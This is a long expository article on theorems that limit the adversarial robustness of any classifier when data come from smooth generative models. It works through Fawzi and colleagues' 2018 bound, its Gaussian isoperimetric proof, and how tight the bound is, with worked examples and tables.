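# Adversarial vulnerability bounds for data drawn from smooth generative models

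## What do the bounds assume, and what do they count as an adversarial example?

An adversarial vulnerability bound is a theorem that limits how well a classifier can withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. A classifier is any rule that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, such as a digit for each photograph of a house number. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a bound of this kind for data generated by passing random Gaussian vectors through a smooth function. If the classifier assigns each label to at most half of the data, at least 80% of data points lie within a distance 2L of a point with a different assigned label. L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a distance. The bound holds however the classifier is trained and whatever its architecture, because the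 proof depends only on how often the classifier assigns each label.

That generality drew attention in 2018. Researchers had known for several years that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network mislabel an image, and they had looked for the cause in the networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the networks' "linear nature" rather than nonlinearity and overfitting, which had been suspected earlier. Alhussein and Omar Fawzi had themselves derived limits in 2015, but only for particular families such as linear and quadratic classifiers. The 2018 bound covers all classifiers, "not necessarily NNs", as a referee for the machine-learning conference stressed in NeurIPS's reviews of *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018). The referee also noted the drawback that a theory that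 applies equally to every classifier cannot identify what, if anything, is wrong with neural networks in particular.

The other attraction was a possible link to images. Other general bounds of the time assumed data spread evenly over a sphere or over strings of bits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved a bound for bit strings in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, but conceded that such distributions do not generate images or voices. They pointed to smooth generative models as a potential way to connect the theory to attacks on real data.

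### Data from a smooth generator

The function in the theorem is a generator g, which takes a latent vector z of d independent standard normal numbers and outputs a data point g(z), such as an image with m pixels. Many image generators work this way. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, call them "push-forward" models. They include variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), two kinds of neural network that learn to turn Gaussian noise into new examples resembling their training data. The push-forward distribution is the distribution of g(z). The probability it gives to a set of images is the Gaussian probability of all the latent vectors that g sends into that set.

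Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the setting with one latent variable and two-dimensional data. Their generator, g(z) = (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), wraps the number line around a circle of radius 1, making one full turn for each unit of z. About 95% of standard normal draws fall between −2 and 2, so the Gaussian wraps around the circle roughly four times. The resulting push-forward distribution is almost perfectly uniform along the circle and assigns no probability to the rest of the plane.

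A classifier f, however, labels the whole plane. Suppose it labels a point "right" if the first coordinate is positive and "left" otherwise. Composing f with g divides the number line into alternating "right" and "left" intervals, each half a unit long, and the share of data labeled "right" is the total Gaussian probability of the "right" intervals. The theorem applies to this division of the latent space, where the distribution is the same Gaussian whatever the images look like.

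Because g is smooth, the result in latent space extends to the images. The Lipschitz constant L of g is the smallest number such that moving z by a distance t never moves g(z) by more than L times t. For the circle, L is 2π, or about 6.28, so a latent step of 0.01 moves the point by at most 0.063.

Fawzi and colleagues state their theorem under a weaker condition. A modulus of continuity ω is a function such that g(z) moves by at most ω(t) when z moves by t; for a Lipschitz generator, ω(t) = Lt. The usual textbook definition requires ω(0) = 0, but theirs does not, so the generator may jump. With ω(t) = 0.5 + 2t, for example, a latent step of 0.1 can move the output by up to 0.7, of which 0.5 may be a sudden jump. This allows data that fall into separate clusters, but the bound then excludes nothing for perturbations smaller than the jump. The theorem converts a distance between images into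 a latent distance through the inverse of ω, and in this example no latent distance corresponds to an image distance below 0.5.

Almost any neural network has a finite Lipschitz constant because, as Salmona and colleagues point out, the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. The assumption therefore matters only when L is small compared with the size of the images. A single steep spot anywhere in the latent space is enough to raise L. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a local Lipschitz constant, which limits the stretching only within a given radius of most latent vectors. Its bound is weaker by the probability of the latent vectors where this limit fails. Its theorem is the main extension of the 2018 result and covers conditional generators, which consist of one generator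 for each class and a probability for each class.

People who build generators want smoothness for reasons unrelated to classifiers. If a generator has learned the factors that vary in its data, the images it produces along a straight line between two latent vectors should change gradually from the first to the last. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) describes this as a test, in which sharp transitions can be a sign that the network has memorised its training images. According to *Smooth Diffusion* (2023), a smooth latent space also makes it easier to recover the latent vector behind an existing picture and to edit one part of a picture without disturbing the rest. Latent diffusion models remove noise step by step in a compressed space and then decode the result. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) still treats their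 lack of smoothness as a weakness relative to GANs.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) aims for a generator in which a latent step of fixed size produces a non-zero change of fixed size in the image. This is not quite what the theorem needs, because it makes the stretching even but still allows L to be large.

### The distance to a change of label

A perturbation is a change that someone adds to a data point, and the robustness of the point is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Fawzi and colleagues define two versions, which differ in where the perturbed point may lie. In-distribution robustness allows only other outputs of the generator. For x = g(z),

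r_in(x) = the minimum of ‖g(z + r) − x‖ over latent shifts r with f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x).

Unconstrained robustness allows any point of the input space, including images that the generator could never produce:

r_unc(x) = the minimum of ‖r‖ over image changes r with f(x + r) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for any norm, or standard measure of length, on the images. Unconstrained robustness matches the usual meaning of an adversarial perturbation. Fawzi and colleagues also report the length of the smallest latent shift that changes the label, which can be bounded without assuming smoothness.

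For every data point x, r_unc(x) ≤ r_in(x), because the unconstrained minimum is taken over the whole input space, which includes every generator output. In the circle example, the left-right classifier from above labels the point (1, 0) "right". The nearest "left" points on the circle are (0, 1) and (0, −1), about 1.41 away. If the perturbation can leave the circle, the label changes at (0, 0), at a distance of 1.

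For each distance η, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a point's in-distribution robustness, r_in(x), is at most η. This probability is the share of points vulnerable at that distance, so bounding it from below limits robustness from above across the distribution. For example, if at least 80% of points have a robustness of 2L or less, the median robustness is at most 2L. The theorem does not limit the robustness of each point separately, since some points may lie far from any boundary. One can also fix the vulnerable share and find the corresponding distance, as Fawzi and colleagues do in their experiments, fixing it at a quarter of the data.

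Any such limit also applies to unconstrained robustness, because a point with r_in(x) ≤ η also has r_unc(x) ≤ η. The limit implies only that a nearby point with another label exists. Finding that point may be computationally infeasible, as Diochnos and colleagues note about definitions of this type.

### A changed prediction or an error

Both formulas for robustness use what Diochnos and colleagues call the prediction-change definition, under which a perturbation is adversarial if it changes the classifier's label, whatever the true label is. Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition, under which a perturbation is adversarial only if the classifier's label at the new point is wrong. If x is the original point, x′ is the perturbed point, f gives the classifier's label and c gives the true label, then the prediction-change condition is f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the error-region condition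 is f(x′) ≠ c(x′). Some work on robust training compares f(x′) with c(x), the true label of the original point.

A perfect classifier shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the true labels on the circle are exactly those of the left-right classifier, and a data point lies just to the right of the top. A tiny step to the left changes the classifier's label, so the point's prediction-change robustness is tiny. But the true label changes at the same place, so the classifier is correct before and after the step, and under the error-region definition no adversarial example exists at any distance. One NeurIPS referee gave a more realistic example, in which a smooth generator of faces also produces blends of two people, and a classifier can easily label a blend as either person.

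The prediction-change definition can also make a rule look far more robust than the error-region definition does. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that accept a string of bits only if certain chosen bits are all 1. Suppose a learned rule checks 20 bits while the true rule checks only 2. By their formulas, an attacker who starts from a random string needs about ten bit flips on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most three to reach a string that the rule gets wrong.

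The two definitions agree if the classifier labels the original points correctly and the true label never changes within the perturbation radius. Diochnos and colleagues consider both conditions reasonable when the original and perturbed images look alike to a person, but not in general.

The 2018 theorem uses the prediction-change definition, and the 2020 theorem of Zhang and colleagues uses the error-region definition. Prediction change is easier to measure because it requires no true labels, which generated images often lack. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2021), which studies quantum classifiers on smoothly generated data, uses prediction change for another reason. The true label of a perturbed image can be hard to define, because the image probably no longer matches a photograph of a real scene, and if it changes gradually from one object into another, there is no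 obvious point at which the label should switch.

Each definition also exempts one kind of classifier. A classifier that gives every input the same label has infinite prediction-change robustness because its prediction never changes, so the general form of the 2018 bound gives zero as the minimum share of vulnerable data. This is why the 80% figure requires that no label cover more than half of the data. The error-region definition exempts a perfect classifier, so Zhang and colleagues bound the intrinsic robustness of classifiers with an error rate of at least some α > 0. Intrinsic robustness here is the highest share of data that any such classifier can label correctly throughout a given perturbation radius.

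## Why must every classifier have data close to a change of label?

Any classifier of generated images divides the latent space into labelled regions, as the left-right classifier did in the circle example. Unless one label covers nearly all of the Gaussian probability, much of that probability must lie close to a boundary between regions, wherever the boundaries are. This follows from a 1970s theorem about Gaussian distributions. Because g is smooth, images generated from points near a boundary are also close to a change of label.

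### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Enlarging a set by a distance t means adding every point within t of it. By the classical isoperimetric inequality, a ball gains the least volume from a given enlargement among all sets of the same volume. The Gaussian version measures sets by their probability under a standard Gaussian instead of their volume. Among sets of equal probability, a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability. Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974), in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, and Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, independently proved the Gaussian version.

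Latała, in *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, gives a compact statement. Write γ(A) for the probability that a standard Gaussian vector lands in the set A, and A_t for A enlarged by t. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a single standard normal variable is at most a. Then

if γ(A) = Φ(a), then γ(A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t).

A half-space attains the right-hand side. The vectors whose first coordinate is at most a form a half-space of probability Φ(a), and enlarging it by t moves its boundary from a to a + t, so its probability becomes Φ(a + t).

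If a half-space holds half of the probability of a standard Gaussian, enlarging it to include every point within distance 1 raises its share from 50% to 84%. In 100 dimensions, the same enlargement raises the share of a ball around the origin from 50% to about 92%, as its radius grows from about 9.97 to 10.97. Two opposite half-spaces that each hold a quarter of the probability fill the whole space before the enlargement reaches 0.7.

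A distance of 1 matters even in 100 dimensions, where a typical vector has length about 10 because its 100 squared coordinates, each about 1 on average, add up to about 100. The distance from a vector to a flat boundary through the origin depends only on the vector's coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, which is standard normal. About 68% of vectors therefore lie within 1 of the boundary, just as in one dimension. The inequality shows that a curved boundary that also divides the probability in half cannot have a smaller share of vectors within that distance.

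Borell's proof explains why half-spaces gain the least from enlargement. It starts from an observation he credits to Poincaré: if points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √n in n dimensions and only the first d coordinates of each point are kept, the distribution of those coordinates approaches a standard Gaussian as n grows. Mathematicians already knew that the sets on the sphere that gain the least from enlargement are caps, the pieces that a flat cut slices off. A cap perpendicular to one of the d retained coordinates corresponds to a half-space after the projection, so in the limit the result for caps becomes the result for half-spaces. *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) lists several later proofs that use different methods, including one that Bobkov derived from an inequality about strings of bits. In all of these proofs, the bound does not depend on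 the dimension d.

### The proof of the bound

Let C_i be the set of latent vectors whose images the classifier labels i, and let p_i be the Gaussian probability of C_i, which is also the share of the data that receives label i. The sets C_1, …, C_K do not overlap and together fill the latent space. Their shapes can be arbitrarily complicated, because the inequality holds for every set that has a well-defined probability.

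For a given label i, the complement of C_i contains all latent vectors with some other label and has probability 1 − p_i. We define a_i by Φ(a_i) = 1 − p_i, so a half-space ending at a_i has the same probability as the complement.

Enlarge the complement by a latent distance t. The enlarged set contains the complement itself, plus those vectors of C_i that lie within t of it. The added vectors are exactly the ones with label i that a latent shift of length t or less can move into another class. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(a_i + t). Subtracting the probability of the original complement leaves

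share of data with label i and within latent distance t of another label ≥ Φ(a_i + t) − Φ(a_i).

Each data point has exactly one label, so these shares do not overlap, and their sum over all K labels is a lower bound on the total. The argument so far does not assume a smooth generator, so the sum limits the distance to a label change in latent space for any generator, even a discontinuous one.

The last step turns latent distances into image distances. By the definition of the modulus of continuity ω, a latent shift of length t moves the image by at most ω(t). To guarantee an image distance of at most η, choose t = ω⁻¹(η). This gives the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues:

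P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ the sum over i of [Φ(a_i + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(a_i)].

For a Lipschitz generator, ω⁻¹(η) is η/L.

One can also convert latent distance to image distance first. In a study of which distributions a generator can produce, Salmona and colleagues used the generator's Lipschitz property to transfer the isoperimetric inequality from latent space to image space. They obtained the same expression for sets of images, with r/L in place of the latent distance. Enlarging the set of all images with another label then gives a bound of the same form.

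A Gaussian latent distribution is convenient, but the proof needs only that a set's probability grow quickly as the set is enlarged. Fawzi and colleagues note that their results extend easily to latent vectors drawn uniformly from a cube. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) counts their 2018 result among the "very special cases" of a bound for distributions with the T2 property, which makes this growth about as fast as it is under a Gaussian.

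### Two classes

With two labels that each cover half of the data, both complements have probability 1/2, so a_1 = a_2 = 0. The sum becomes 2(Φ(t) − 1/2), and for a Lipschitz generator

P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ 2Φ(η/L) − 1.

This is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within η/L of zero. Half of the data therefore lie within about 0.67L of a label change, 68% within L, and 95% within 2L. If a classifier splits the latent space with a flat boundary through the origin, exactly these shares of the latent points lie within the corresponding latent distances of the boundary.

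Fawzi and colleagues also offer a simpler formula for any number of labels, on the condition that none covers more than half of the data:

P(r_in(x) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

At η = 2L this gives 83%, which they round down to 80% in their account of the theorem. The gap comes from simplifications in the derivation. For two equal classes, the share of points that escape is twice the normal probability beyond 2, or 4.6%, while the simple formula allows 17%. The derivation starts from an estimate of the normal tail that is accurate to within about 4% at this point. The estimate's denominator grows with the latent distance t, but the next step drops t to get a simpler expression. At t = 2 this inflates the estimated escaping share by a factor of 2.9. A further simplification adds a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25.

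The second factor makes the simple formula negative for latent distances below about 0.67, so it rules nothing out. The full sum still guarantees that nearly half of the data are vulnerable at these distances.

The factor is also unnecessary. For the half-line of negative numbers, Liao and colleagues use the familiar fact that the probability left outside the enlarged set falls at least as fast as exp(−t²/2). A slightly more careful version covers every class. Write φ for the standard normal density. For s ≥ a, φ(s + t) = φ(s) · exp(−st − t²/2), which is at most φ(s) · exp(−at − t²/2). Integrating over s above a shows that the probability beyond a + t is at most exp(−at − t²/2) times the probability beyond a. If no label covers more than half of the data, every a_i is at least zero, and the bound becomes 1 − exp(−t²/2). At 2L this is 86%, less than the 95% from the full sum.

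The guarantee weakens once one label dominates. If a classifier gives one label to 90% of the data and the other to 10%, the sum at 2L is 76%. At a split of 99% to 1%, it falls to 37%.

### More classes

For ten labels that each cover a tenth of the data, every complement has probability 0.9 and every a_i is 1.2816. The sum is 10 × (Φ(1.2816 + t) − 0.9). A quarter of the data must lie within the latent distance t at which this sum equals 0.25. At that distance, Φ(1.2816 + t) = 0.925, so 1.2816 + t = 1.4395 and t = 0.158.

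Fawzi and colleagues did this calculation for a generator of house-number images with d = 100 latent variables. A typical latent vector then has length 10, and 0.158 is about 0.016 of that, which matches the 16 × 10⁻³ they report as the theoretical limit on latent robustness. The number depends only on the ten equal classes and on d, not on the generator's smoothness.

The same calculation for other numbers of equal classes gives the following limits on the latent distance to a label change. If the generator is Lipschitz with constant L, multiplying these limits by L gives limits on the image distance.

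| Number of classes | A quarter of the data lie within | Half lie within | 95% lie within | Average is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the average distance to a label change, found by integrating, over all distances t, the largest share of data that can be further than t from a label change. For ten classes, Fawzi and colleagues give 0.48 as their limit on this average.

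More classes mean more vulnerability because smaller classes have a larger share of their members near the boundary. The best shape for keeping a class's members away from its boundary is a half-space. Its boundary passes through the origin if the class holds half of the data, and lies 1.28 away from the origin if the class holds a tenth. The Gaussian density falls ever more steeply with distance from the origin, so the smaller class's members are more concentrated near their boundary. At a latent distance of 0.5, at least 38% of the larger class is vulnerable, compared with at least 63% of the smaller one.

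The smaller a class is, the larger the share of it that must lie within a given distance of the boundary. If no label covers more than half of the data, each class is therefore at least as vulnerable as a class of exactly one half. Under this condition, which Fawzi and colleagues also attach to their 80% figure, the two-class figure of 95% within 2L applies to any number of labels.

More classes tend to bring data closer to a change of label, because splitting one of a classifier's labels in two keeps the old boundaries and adds a new one, so no point ends up further from a label change than before. Fawzi and colleagues point out that this trend agrees with experiments, where robustness fell as the number of classes rose, whereas a 2016 bound had implied the opposite. The effect is slow, however. Going from ten classes to a thousand does not quite halve the distance from a label change within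 which half of the data must lie.

For at least five equal classes the conference paper prints a closed formula, its equation 4, that shows the dependence on K:

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) · exp(−η · √(log(K² / (4π log K)))).

The square root is a lower estimate of a_i, equal to 1.11 for ten classes, where the true value is 1.28. The second exponent mistakenly has the image distance η where the proof gives the latent distance ω⁻¹(η). In their February 2018 preprint, Fawzi and colleagues correctly state the formula for latent distances, with the same distance in both exponents.

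The difference matters whenever L is far from 1. Suppose there is one latent variable, the generator is g(z) = 10z, and ten labels cover consecutive intervals of equal probability. L is 10, so an image distance of 10 corresponds to a latent distance of 1. Only points deep inside the two outermost intervals, about 2.3% of the data, are further than that from a label change, so 97.7% are vulnerable. The printed formula gives a lower bound of more than 99.99%, which is false. Using ω⁻¹(η) in the second exponent gives a valid lower bound of 75%. If L is below 1, the printed bound is still valid but lower than necessary.

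### Where dimension enters

The number of latent variables, d, does not appear in the theorem, although adversarial examples have a reputation as a high-dimensional phenomenon and Fawzi and colleagues present their result as one about generators with a large latent space. Salmona and colleagues call their version "dimension free", and it does not include the number of latent variables, the number of pixels or the dimension of the surface on which the images lie.

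Whether 2L is a small distance depends on the dimension d. In latent space, distances can be compared with the length of a typical latent vector, which averages between √(d − 1) and √d. For two equal classes and d = 100, 68% of latent vectors lie within 1 of a label change, which is a tenth of the typical length. For d = 10,000, the same share lies within a hundredth of the typical length. For images, Fawzi and colleagues scale the data so that the average norm of an image equals that of a latent vector. The average image norm is then about √d, so 2L is small by comparison when L is much smaller than √d. They conclude that in this case small adversarial perturbations exist for every classifier.

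One NeurIPS referee for the paper by Fawzi and colleagues found this reasoning unclear and possibly wrong. The submission used d for the dimension of the data in one place and of the latent space in another, and the referee saw no reason why the norm of an image should grow with the number of latent variables. The referee also questioned holding L constant as the dimension grows, because L grows in proportion when the dimension of the data is increased by enlarging the generated images. Elsewhere the submission treated the data as normalised, which would fix the norm of an image, and the referee doubted that all these assumptions could hold together.

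The published paper answers with a normalised Lipschitz constant for data that have not been rescaled:

L′ = L × (average norm of z) / (average norm of g(z)).

Replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of identical pixels doubles the width and height of every image. It also doubles every Euclidean distance between images, and therefore L. The norm of every image doubles too, so L′ stays the same. The perturbation that the theorem guarantees doubles in length but stays the same size relative to the image's norm.

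Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a matching result that does not require a generator. They enlarged MNIST's 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on at least a given share of a class at distance ε if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on at least that share at distance bε. Resolution alone therefore does not change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. The referee was right about how L behaves, and normalisation deals with this particular case.

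The bound does not explain the effect of the latent dimension d, because d cancels when 2L′ is divided by the average norm of z, leaving 2L divided by the average norm of g(z). Relative to the size of the images, the guaranteed perturbation depends only on L. A larger d makes it smaller only if L′ stays roughly constant, or at least grows more slowly than √d. That is an assumption about generators, and whether it holds depends on what the extra latent variables do.

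The bound holds for images of pure noise. Suppose the generator applies Φ to each latent variable separately, so pixel i is Φ(zᵢ). The pixels are then independent and spread evenly between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Φ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/√(2π), so L is about 0.40 for any number of pixels. With two equal classes, 95% of these images lie within 0.80 of a label change, less than the change of 1 made by turning a single pixel from black to white. The typical norm of an image is √(d/3), so 0.80 is 14% of it for 100 pixels and 1.4% for 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues derive the same inequality for points spread evenly in a cube. In their version, the distance is multiplied by √(2π), which equals 1/L for this generator.

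The conclusion fails if the extra latent variables have no effect on the image. Fawzi and colleagues note in the preprint that adding such dummy variables increases the norm of z while the distance to a label change stays the same. They exclude this case by assuming that every latent variable affects the image's appearance. That assumption is too weak to support the conclusion, since a variable can affect the image and still contribute almost nothing to the variety of the images.

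For 2L to be small compared with the typical distance between two images, d must still be large. If two latent vectors z and z′ are drawn independently, their average squared distance is 2d, so the average squared Euclidean distance between the images g(z) and g(z′) is at most 2dL². Let D be the square root of this second average, which is a typical distance between two random images. Then L is at least D/√(2d), and 2L is at least D × √(2/d). With 100 latent variables, 2L is at least 14% of D. Reaching 10% requires at least 200 latent variables, and they all have to contribute about equally.

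D is in some ways a better yardstick for perturbations than the norm of an image. Brightening every image by the same amount increases the norms but doesn't change L, D or any distance to a label change, so the perturbations look smaller relative to the norm although the classification problem is the same. The circle from the previous section has one latent variable and L = 2π, so 2L is about 12.6. No two points on the circle are more than 2 apart, so the theorem's bound, that 95% of the points lie within 2L of a label change, is true but uninformative there.

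## How tight is the inequality itself?

Fawzi and colleagues derive their bound by limiting the latent distance to a label change, then converting that distance to image distance. Either step can overstate how robust a classifier can be. The latent limit is exact if the classifier divides the latent space optimally, and the conversion is exact if the generator stretches the route to the nearest boundary by the full factor L. Some two-class classifiers attain the latent limit, but with ten classes the best known division of the latent space falls about a fifth short of it. The conversion can make the bound several times too large.

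### Two classes and a flat boundary

With two equal classes, a flat boundary through the origin attains the latent limit exactly (see the previous section), so no general bound on latent distance can improve on it. A flat boundary also attains the limit when the classes are unequal. If it lies where the first coordinate equals a, the theorem's sum is the probability that this coordinate falls between a − t and a + t. Milman and Neeman (2018), in *The Gaussian Multi-Bubble Conjecture*, credit Carlen and Kerce with proving that half-spaces are the only minimisers, apart from differences of zero probability.

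A boundary that is flat in latent space can be strongly curved in image space. For example, the generator g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + 3 sin z₂, z₂) shifts each horizontal row of the latent plane sideways, which turns the line z₁ = 0 into a wave that swings 3 units to either side. A classifier whose boundary follows this wave attains the latent limit, but one with a straight vertical boundary through the origin does not, because its boundary is a wave in latent space. Fawzi and colleagues therefore suggest that robust classifiers should have linear boundaries in latent space, even if the classifiers are highly nonlinear functions of the image.

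For image distances, they prove equality only when the smoothness condition holds with equality, meaning that g(z) and g(z′) are always exactly ω(‖z − z′‖) apart. Few generators could satisfy this. If ω(t) = Lt and distances are Euclidean, g must multiply every distance by L, so it can only combine rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling. Such a map keeps flat boundaries flat, which excludes the wave.

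With some generators, no classifier can have a flat latent boundary. The circle generator from the first section produces the same point for z = 0.3 and z = 1.3, so the labels from any classifier of its outputs repeat every unit along the number line. The left-right classifier changes label every half unit, so every latent vector lies within 0.25 of a label change. The theorem guarantees that distance for only 20% of them.

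Fawzi and colleagues show that the shape of a classifier's regions can make it much less robust. They divide the latent space into unit cubes and give neighbouring cubes opposite labels, as on a checkerboard. Each label covers half of the probability, so the theorem gives the same bound as for a flat boundary. But a latent vector is further than η from a label change only if all d of its coordinates are further than η from a whole number. They prove that at least 1 − (1 − η)^d of the points lie within η of a label change. For d = 100 and η = 0.01 this is 63%, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary.

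The true vulnerable share is even higher. The fractional part of a standard normal variable is almost perfectly uniform, for the same reason that the Gaussian spreads evenly around the circle. Each coordinate is therefore safe with probability 1 − 2η, and the vulnerable share is very nearly 1 − (1 − 2η)^d, or 87% here. The theorem limits how robust the best classifier can be, and a particular classifier can be far less robust.

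### Three or more classes

The theorem's sum treats each class as a half-space. Two classes can both be half-spaces, because the complement of a half-space is another half-space, but Schechtman (2011) points out in *Approximate Gaussian isoperimetry for k sets* that three classes cannot all be. If two half-spaces on opposite sides of the origin each hold a third of the probability, the remaining class is the strip between them, which has two boundaries.

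The following figures for three equal classes are an original calculation, not a published result. In the theorem each a_i is 0.431, and for small η each class contributes φ(0.431)η, or 0.364η, for a total of 1.091η. If a latent plane is divided into three 120-degree sectors, the boundaries are three half-lines from the origin. A full line through the origin has 2φ(0)η = 0.798η of the probability within η of it, so a half-line has 0.399η and three half-lines have 1.197η. The sectors therefore leave about 10% more of the data vulnerable than the bound requires. Three parallel strips leave even more vulnerable, 1.454η. The relative gap between the sectors and the bound shrinks slightly at larger distances. At a distance of 0.54, the bound guarantees that at least 50% of the data is vulnerable, and the sectors leave 54% vulnerable.

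No partition into three equal classes does better than the sectors at small distances. This is a case of the Gaussian multi-bubble theorem, which Milman and Neeman proved for any number of cells from 2 to d + 1. Among partitions with given cell probabilities, the ones they call simplicial clusters have the smallest total boundary, where each piece of boundary is weighted by the Gaussian density there. They are the only minimisers, again apart from differences of zero probability. When the K cells have equal probability, the cluster assigns each latent vector to the nearest of K points that are equally far from one another and centred on the origin. Unequal probabilities shift the whole pattern. Two cells are half-spaces, and three cells have flat boundaries that meet at 120 degrees.

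The proof treats the smallest possible boundary as a function of the cells' probabilities. The second derivatives of this function satisfy an inequality, which becomes an equality for simplicial clusters. A maximum principle, applied to the difference between this function and the corresponding one for simplicial clusters, then shows that no partition with the same cell probabilities can have a smaller boundary than a simplicial cluster. The main new step is proving that the cells of a stable partition are convex and have flat sides.

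The theorem makes it possible to calculate the gap for more classes. If the K points lie on the K axes of a K-dimensional space, each vector belongs to the cell of its largest coordinate. The share of vectors within a small distance η of a boundary is then, by integration by parts, √2 · M · η, where M is the average of the largest of K independent standard normal variables. The resulting figures below, like those for the sectors, are original calculations.

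| Equal classes | Share within small η, from the bound | Share within small η, best partition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80η | 0.80η | 0% |
| 3 | 1.09η | 1.20η | 10% |
| 10 | 1.75η | 2.18η | 24% |
| 100 | 2.67η | 3.55η | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.37η | 4.58η | 36% |

As the number of classes grows, the ratio between the two shares approaches √2, so the gap never becomes large. Schechtman had already proved that the best boundary for K equal cells grows like √(log K), as the bound does, but did not find the constant. For ten classes, the previous section gave 0.158 as the latent distance within which a quarter of the data must lie. The simplicial cluster attains about 0.13, so the true limit is between 0.13 and 0.158.

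It could lie above 0.13 because the multi-bubble theorem concerns only small distances. Latała notes that for a single set, a limit on the boundary is equivalent to a limit on every enlargement. The enlarged set is still a set, so the inequality applies again at each small step. With three or more classes, removing a layer around the boundaries leaves pieces with gaps between them, so the theorem, which is about partitions, no longer applies.

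The theorem also doesn't cover more than d + 1 classes. With ten latent variables, labeling each vector by the signs of its coordinates gives 1,024 equally probable classes. About 8.0η of the probability then lies within a small distance η of a boundary, while the bound gives 3.4η. Schechtman asked in 2011 whether partitions of this kind are the best possible, up to a constant, when there are 2^d classes.

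Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, applied the multi-bubble theorem to generators. If the real data form separate clusters, a continuous generator must map the latent vectors near the borders between cells to images outside every cluster. They considered at most d + 1 equally likely clusters, under a condition that holds when the clusters are roughly equidistant. For large enough L, a generator whose latent cells form a simplicial cluster puts almost the highest possible share of its output inside the real clusters. They could not show that only such generators are optimal, because the best partition for a fixed distance from the boundary is unknown.

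Issenhuth and colleagues also tested how close trained GANs come to this geometry. A separate classifier labelled the generated images, and a linear model then predicted each label from the latent vector. The linear model was correct for 90% of images from a GAN trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was correct for 65% or 71%, depending on the generator's architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was correct for only 31% and 27%, but those generators had 64 latent variables, too few for the theorem to apply. The photograph results probably overstate the linear model's accuracy, because they kept only images that the classifier labelled with at least 70% confidence, which tends to remove latent vectors near the boundaries. On both photograph sets, wider generators produced more realistic images and had latent classes that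 were easier to separate linearly.

### Uneven stretching

Even a classifier with the best latent regions can fall well short of the bound in image distance, because L is the largest stretching in any direction at any latent vector. For the wave generator, L is 3.3, reached where neighbouring rows slide past each other fastest. The theorem therefore allows half of the data to be further than 2.2 from a label change. But a step along a row moves the output only by the length of the step, so half of the data lie within 0.67 of the wave.

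The bound can be tight even when the generator stretches some directions more than others. If g(z₁, z₂) = (10z₁, z₂), then L is 10, and a classifier that splits the data by the sign of z₁ attains the bound exactly, while one that splits by the sign of z₂ is ten times less robust. Every classifier falls short of the bound if several classes need boundaries that face in different directions, as the three sectors do, or if the generator stretches by the full factor L only in some places.

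Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how fast the image changes in each latent direction at randomly chosen latent vectors of several pretrained GANs. The squares of these rates spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the image changed roughly 300 to 100,000 times as fast in the fastest direction as in the slowest. They measured image distance with a neural network that approximates human judgements of similarity, but squared pixel differences gave a very similar pattern in the three image generators they checked.

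The useful comparison for the bound is between the largest stretch and the typical one. The reported counts of how many directions carry 99% of the total squared stretching give a minimum for the ratio between them. If 17 of 120 directions carry 99% of the total, the largest squared stretch is at least a seventeenth of that 99%, so the largest stretch is at least 2.6 times the root-mean-square over all 120 directions.

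| Generator | Latent variables | Directions carrying 99% | Largest stretch relative to typical, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBiGAN (varied photographs) | 120 | 21 | 2.4 |
| DCGAN (clothing) | 120 | 17 | 2.6 |
| Progressive GAN (faces) | 512 | 57 | 3.0 |
| StyleGAN2 (faces) | 512 | 7 | 8.5 |

At any one latent vector, the ratio is at most √d, where d is the number of latent variables. This limit is about 11 for 120 latent variables and 23 for 512. *The Geometry of Memorization* (2026) states it for flow-matching models.

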